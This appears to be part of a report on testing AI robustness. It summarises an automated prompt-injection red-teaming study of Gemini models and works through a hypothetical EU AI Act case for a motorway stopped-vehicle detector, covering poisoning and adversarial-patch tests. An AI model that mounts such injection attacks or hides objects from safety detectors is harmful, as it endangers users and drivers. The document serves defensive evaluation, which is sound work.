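By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude had success rates below 1% against attacks carried over from the public competition. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They let AI models act as attackers in 100 scenarios and varied how capable the attacker was. This table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model held out for 150 attempts:

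| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model in the study. It resisted the weaker attackers in every scenario, but a copy of itself in only 87%. When that copy could make up to 320 attempts, the figure fell to 66%.

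Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, and most of the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. A model may follow a harmless instruction but refuse a dangerous one, so the results don't measure how often attackers could do real damage to a finished product. They do show that a model can get a perfect score because the attacker is weak.

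### How to read a pass

Suppose the motorway operator requires its plate reader to read at least 95% of 2,000 altered plates correctly. The testers design stickers that cover at most 5% of each plate and spend two weeks adapting them to the system. The plate reader gets 97% right and passes.

The operator can now say that this version of the system withstood these testers, with this much time and stickers of this size. This is useful evidence because most drivers have less time and know less about the model, so they will probably do worse than the testers. But the result doesn't cover reflective film, larger stickers or the next version of the model.

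A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that there is none, because the tester may not have been good enough. A certified bound removes this doubt for the changes it covers. For everything else, the operator should ask how hard the testers tried. If they can't break even an older version with a known weakness, their failure to break the new one is little evidence that the new one is robust.

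Perfect robustness is also the wrong standard for most systems. Google DeepMind (2025) says of its Gemini models that no model is "completely immune" and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. If fooling the plate reader takes a specialist a week, hardly anybody will do it to avoid a €30 toll. The same protection would be far too weak for a system that approves million-euro payments.

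A passing result can also go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 100% to 87% because the attacker improved, and attackers can rent better models as soon as developers release them. The operator should therefore set a date for the next test, even if it doesn't plan to update the plate reader.

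## Combining a security certificate with separate evaluation

A hypothetical provider sells a detector that uses roadside cameras to find vehicles stopped on a motorway. When it finds one, it closes the lane by lighting a red X on the signs above, without waiting for an operator. The provider holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and a road authority wants to buy the detector. All figures about the provider and detector are invented.

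### Is the detector high-risk?

Annex III of the AI Act covers AI systems used as safety components in road traffic management. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), such a system is high-risk only if it directly protects against physical harm and its user is an organisation that an EU country has identified as critical. An assessor should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

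The automatic lane closure probably makes the detector high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its help site for the Act, classes a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. It does not give that classification to an electricity-grid system that is one of several safety measures and only warns the control centre of likely incidents. A detector that only sent operators a message might fall outside the category for the same reason.

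The provider may not know whether a customer counts as critical, because the customer can keep this confidential. According to the guidelines, the customer can instead require compliance with the Act in its tender. The Commission has promised the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

In this case the road authority is critical and has no backup system, so Article 15 will apply if the provider starts selling the detector after 2 December 2027.

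### From duties to tests

The provider goes through Article 15 and writes down what it can already show for each duty. The table assumes the certificate's scope includes the detector and the team that builds it, and that the provider has chosen the controls in the second column. The road authority can check the first assumption in the scope statement and the second in the Statement of Applicability. The detector doesn't learn after sale, so the rule on feedback loops doesn't apply.

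| Duty | Evidence from the certified ISMS | What is missing | Test | Acceptance criterion | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Records of model versions, protected test footage | How many stopped vehicles the detector finds | Run it on 2,000 recorded stops and 10,000 hours of normal traffic | Detects at least 95% of all stops within 20 seconds, with at most 4 false lane closures | Test lead |
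| Consistent performance | A procedure for approving changes | Losses that occur without a change | Each month, people watch random footage until they have found 300 stops | Detector found at least 93% of them within 20 seconds | Operations manager |
| Natural robustness | Backups and spare servers | Performance in rain, fog, glare and darkness, or with a shaking camera | Repeat the 2,000 stops with each disturbance, at levels measured on site | At least 90% within 20 seconds under every disturbance | Test lead |
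| Fail-safe plans | A plan for outages | What happens when the system is running but the camera is blocked | Cover the lens or freeze the picture 100 times | An operator gets an alarm within 10 seconds every time | Safety engineer |
| Ordinary cybersecurity | Access control, patching | Weaknesses in this particular product | Penetration test of the camera, the detector and the link to the signs | No serious weakness left open | Security manager |
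| Data and model poisoning | Access limits and hashes for training data | Labels that were wrong from the start, hidden weaknesses in bought components | Relabel 2,000 random training clips, try known trigger patterns | At most 10 wrong labels, and no pattern hides a vehicle | Data manager |
| Adversarial examples and model flaws | Threat intelligence | Whether a patterned sheet can hide a car | Two weeks of adaptive attacks, then 200 trials on a closed road | Misses at most 10 of 200 covered cars | Machine-learning lead |
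| Confidentiality attacks | Encryption, access control | What the outputs reveal about the training footage | Guess from the outputs whether a clip was in the training data | At most 55% of guesses correct, where chance gives 50% | Security manager |

The monthly threshold is lower than the one for release because a sample of 300 stops can fall a little short by chance.

The road authority should also work out what each criterion means in daily use. With 100 cameras running all day, four false closures per 10,000 hours is about one a day. False alarms can undermine an otherwise useful system. In 2022, between 63.8% and 83.5% of alerts from a similar system on English motorways were false, depending on the region, according to TransportXtra's *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways, ORR finds*. Each false alert automatically put an obstruction warning on the signs, and the regulator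 feared drivers and operators would lose confidence in the system.

#### Why the criterion counts all stops

The English system uses radar instead of cameras, but its results show how much the wording of a criterion matters. The *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026), from Britain's Office of Rail and Road (ORR), reports that the system detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles in 2025 tests, or 85%, against a target of at least 80%. The average time to an alert was 16.2 seconds, within the limit of 20, although only 88% of the detections came within 20 seconds.

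A driver stuck in a live lane needs the system to detect the vehicle quickly. Combining the figures shows that it detected only about 75% of all stopped vehicles within 20 seconds (0.88 × 786 / 926). Highways Magazine's *SVD performance worsening* objected that the previous year's figures also left out missed vehicles. The hypothetical provider's criterion avoids this problem by counting a late detection as a miss.

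### How the results enter the ISMS

Suppose the detector finds 1,930 of the 2,000 stops (96.5%) within 20 seconds in clear weather, but only 1,680 (84%) in heavy rain. It passes the accuracy test but fails the robustness test.

The provider adds this to its risk register, the list of risks it manages through the ISMS:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | In heavy rain, the detector leaves a lane open behind a stopped vehicle |
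| Owner | Product director |
| Treatment | Retrain the model, and have operators watch the cameras during heavy rain |
| Control | Robustness test before every release |
| Evidence | Test report, with the hash of the tested model |
| Status | Open; no release until the model passes |

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has no robustness test, so the provider adds one to its Statement of Applicability as an additional control. An internal auditor can then check that someone ran the test, that the threshold was set beforehand, and that the hash in the report matches the deployed model.

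ISO/IEC 27001 allows the product director to accept the risk of heavy rain. The documentation would then comply with the standard, but the detector would still fail to detect 16% of stopped vehicles in time. This would endanger drivers, who have no say in the decision. The provider's release procedure should therefore state that a failed test blocks the release, even if the risk register lists the risk as accepted.

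Keeping audit findings and test findings in separate columns also helps. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes this for ISO/IEC 42001. Its method takes a row from the audit and adds a separate finding on the system, leaving the auditor's finding unchanged. For the detector, the audit column would record that the provider tested for rain as planned, and the test column would record that the model failed.

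The paper applies the method in retrospect to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. That is weak evidence that the method would have given a warning, since anyone who knows how an incident happened can find the gap more easily. But separate columns take almost no effort and make it harder to mistake a tidy process for a good result.

### When to test again

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, recommends reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes and when somebody identifies an unexpected risk. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) also mentions data drift and changes in where the system is used. One of its examples is an AI system that looks for cyberattacks inside Scania vehicles. New firmware can change a vehicle's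 normal network traffic, so the model may need a review even if it hasn't changed.

The detector's provider could use these triggers:

| Trigger | How the provider learns of it | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Change request | Accuracy and natural robustness every time; the attack test after a major change |
| New data, such as footage from a tunnel | Installation order | Accuracy and natural robustness on footage from the new site |
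| A newly published attack | Threat intelligence | The attack test, using the new method |
| A monthly result below 93% | Monitoring | Accuracy by site and weather, to find the cause |
| Six months since the last full test | Calendar | Everything |

An information security management system (ISMS) already has procedures for changes, threats and monitoring, so the provider mostly has to connect them to the tests of accuracy and robustness. These procedures could still miss a tree growing in front of a camera. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) has asked National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, to develop a way to measure how things like vegetation reduce its radar coverage.

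The retest also has to cover enough sites. ORR reported in December 2022 that the radar system was not meeting its targets, and National Highways upgraded the software. At three pilot sites, the upgraded system detected 91% to 97% of stopped vehicles (ORR, 2023). In a letter, *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*, ORR's chief executive welcomed this but urged caution, because the pilot covered only three sites and National Highways had changed how it calculated the results (Larkinson, 2023). By then, the upgrade was already running at the other sites.

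The caution was justified. Highways Magazine reported that five of the 21 sites National Highways tested that year detected less than 80%, and the worst detected only 66%. The provider of the camera detector should likewise retest at its most difficult sites as well as those where it developed the update.

### A yearly audit and six new models

The certification body audits the provider once a year, while the provider releases a new model every two months. If the auditors look at the records of only one release, they miss the other five, although the certificate remains valid through all six.

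The audit is still useful. If the auditors find that the provider skipped a test or released a model that had failed, the road authority has good reason to distrust the other releases. But to learn how well the current model works, the authority needs the test report for that version.

The provider can run recorded footage through a new model overnight, but two weeks of attacks on each of six releases would take twelve weeks a year. It therefore makes sense to run the attack test only twice a year and after major changes. The provider should then tell its customers which version was attacked, since it may be two versions old.

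Small losses can also add up. If the provider compares each release only with the previous one and accepts a loss of up to half a percentage point, the detection rate could fall from 98% to 95% in a year without any release failing this comparison. The provider should therefore also compare each new model with the original, and keep the fixed threshold.

### When the certificate or access falls short

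#### The supplier shares only a certificate

Suppose the provider buys the model from a supplier. It asks how accurate the model is, and the supplier sends its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. This answers none of the questions in the "What is missing" column. The provider can ask for:

- the certificate's scope and the Statement of Applicability
- test reports for the exact version it is buying, with a description of the footage
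- permission and technical access to test the model on its own footage
- notice of new versions, and the right to keep the old one until it has tested the new one.

The written agreement under Article 25 of the AI Act gives the provider some legal leverage over the supplier. If the supplier is worried about trade secrets, an independent laboratory could examine the training data and report only the results.

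If the supplier still refuses, the provider can measure accuracy, simulate rain and cover cars with patterned sheets, because none of these tests requires knowledge of the model's internal values. But it can't check the labels in training data it has never seen. The certificate is no substitute for that check, because wrong labels can be stored securely. That part of the poisoning row therefore remains unresolved, and the provider has to justify using the model anyway or find another supplier.

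#### The certificate excludes the model team

If the provider's certificate covers its cloud hosting in Rotterdam but not its model team in Gdańsk, much of the second column of the evidence table will be empty. No certification auditor will have checked who can change the training data. The accuracy figure will also be less trustworthy, because someone in Gdańsk could have removed the hardest clips from the test.

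The road authority can ask the provider to extend the scope at the next audit and put the date in the contract. Until then, it can ask for an internal audit of the model team's access rights and change records. It can also run an acceptance test on footage that only the authority holds. This test is probably the best option for accuracy, because nobody at the provider can tamper with the footage.

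If the provider offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, the authority should read its scope too. BSI notes that ISO/IEC 42001 requires a separate scope statement, which must identify the AI systems, datasets and pipelines.

#### The customer cannot run white-box tests

The road authority can't see the model's internal values, so it can't run gradient attacks or try to prove that the model is robust. It can still compare the detector's alerts with what happened on the road.

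National Highways does this for its radar system when it installs the equipment and then once a year. Its testers review 24 hours of CCTV footage from each site, note every vehicle that stops, and check whether the system sent an alert. They also check each alert against the footage to find false ones. The hypothetical authority could test the camera detector the same way, though its testers should use separate cameras where possible. Otherwise, rain on the lens might hide a stopped vehicle from both the detector and the testers.

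The English results also show why a customer shouldn't rely on availability figures alone. In 2025 the radar system was available 98.7% of the time, the kind of performance an ISMS is meant to protect, but it missed 15% of stopped vehicles in that year's tests.

National averages can hide weak sites. ORR found that six of the 25 sites missed the detection target, although the system passed nationally. On one stretch of the M1 motorway, the system detected 76% of 29 stopped vehicles. With so few vehicles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 88%, so the result could be due to chance. But that site had missed the target three years in a row, which is harder to explain by chance. ORR has recommended that National Highways consider larger samples and more frequent tests.

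To test resistance to deliberate attacks, the authority can ask the provider to pay for a white-box test by an independent laboratory. The laboratory's report should state the threat model, how long the attackers tried and how often they succeeded. The authority can also park a few covered cars on a closed road and see whether the red X appears.

### Does separate evaluation duplicate work?

A badly organised separate evaluation can repeat work the provider already does when it describes its systems, audits its processes and investigates incidents. Kapusta and colleagues warn that separate reviews can force developers to re-run tests or write several slightly different reports for different offices. They recommend collecting existing evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a claim about the system is true. In its article *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act*, ISACA, an association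 for IT auditors, also expects organisations to fit AI reviews into their existing audit schedules and evidence stores.

The provider can share a good deal, with some additions:

| What the ISMS already has | What the provider adds for the detector |
|---|---|
| System descriptions and inventories | Model versions, training data and conditions of use |
| Internal audits | Somebody on the audit team who understands the test reports |
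| Incident handling | Missed vehicles and false closures, even when nobody attacked the system |
| Supplier contracts | Access for testing and notice of new models |

Buscemi and colleagues break the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems down into 66 checks and label each one as a control, such as keeping records, or a test of how the system behaves. Fifty-three are controls, so a well-run management system could help with much of the work. For Article 15, however, five of the seven checks are tests.

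Even that list is too short for the detector, because the only check it includes under accuracy is whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A detector that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time would pass, but no road authority should buy it. Buscemi and colleagues put performance results under technical documentation instead. Their Scania example mixes finished work with recommendations and reports no test results, so it is more useful as a way to organise evidence than as proof that the approach works.

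The provider can't replace a missing measurement with another team's test. Kapusta and colleagues describe how penetration testers and a safety board could both approve a robot without noticing that a manipulated image makes it move dangerously. One person at the detector's provider should therefore read the security and model tests together and look for attacks that neither covers.

Suppose the provider budgets 40 working days for documents, audits and incident handling, and 60 for testing the detector. Using the ISMS might cut the 40 days to 15, but it would save very little of the 60, because somebody still has to run the model on 2,000 stops and park 200 covered cars on a closed road.
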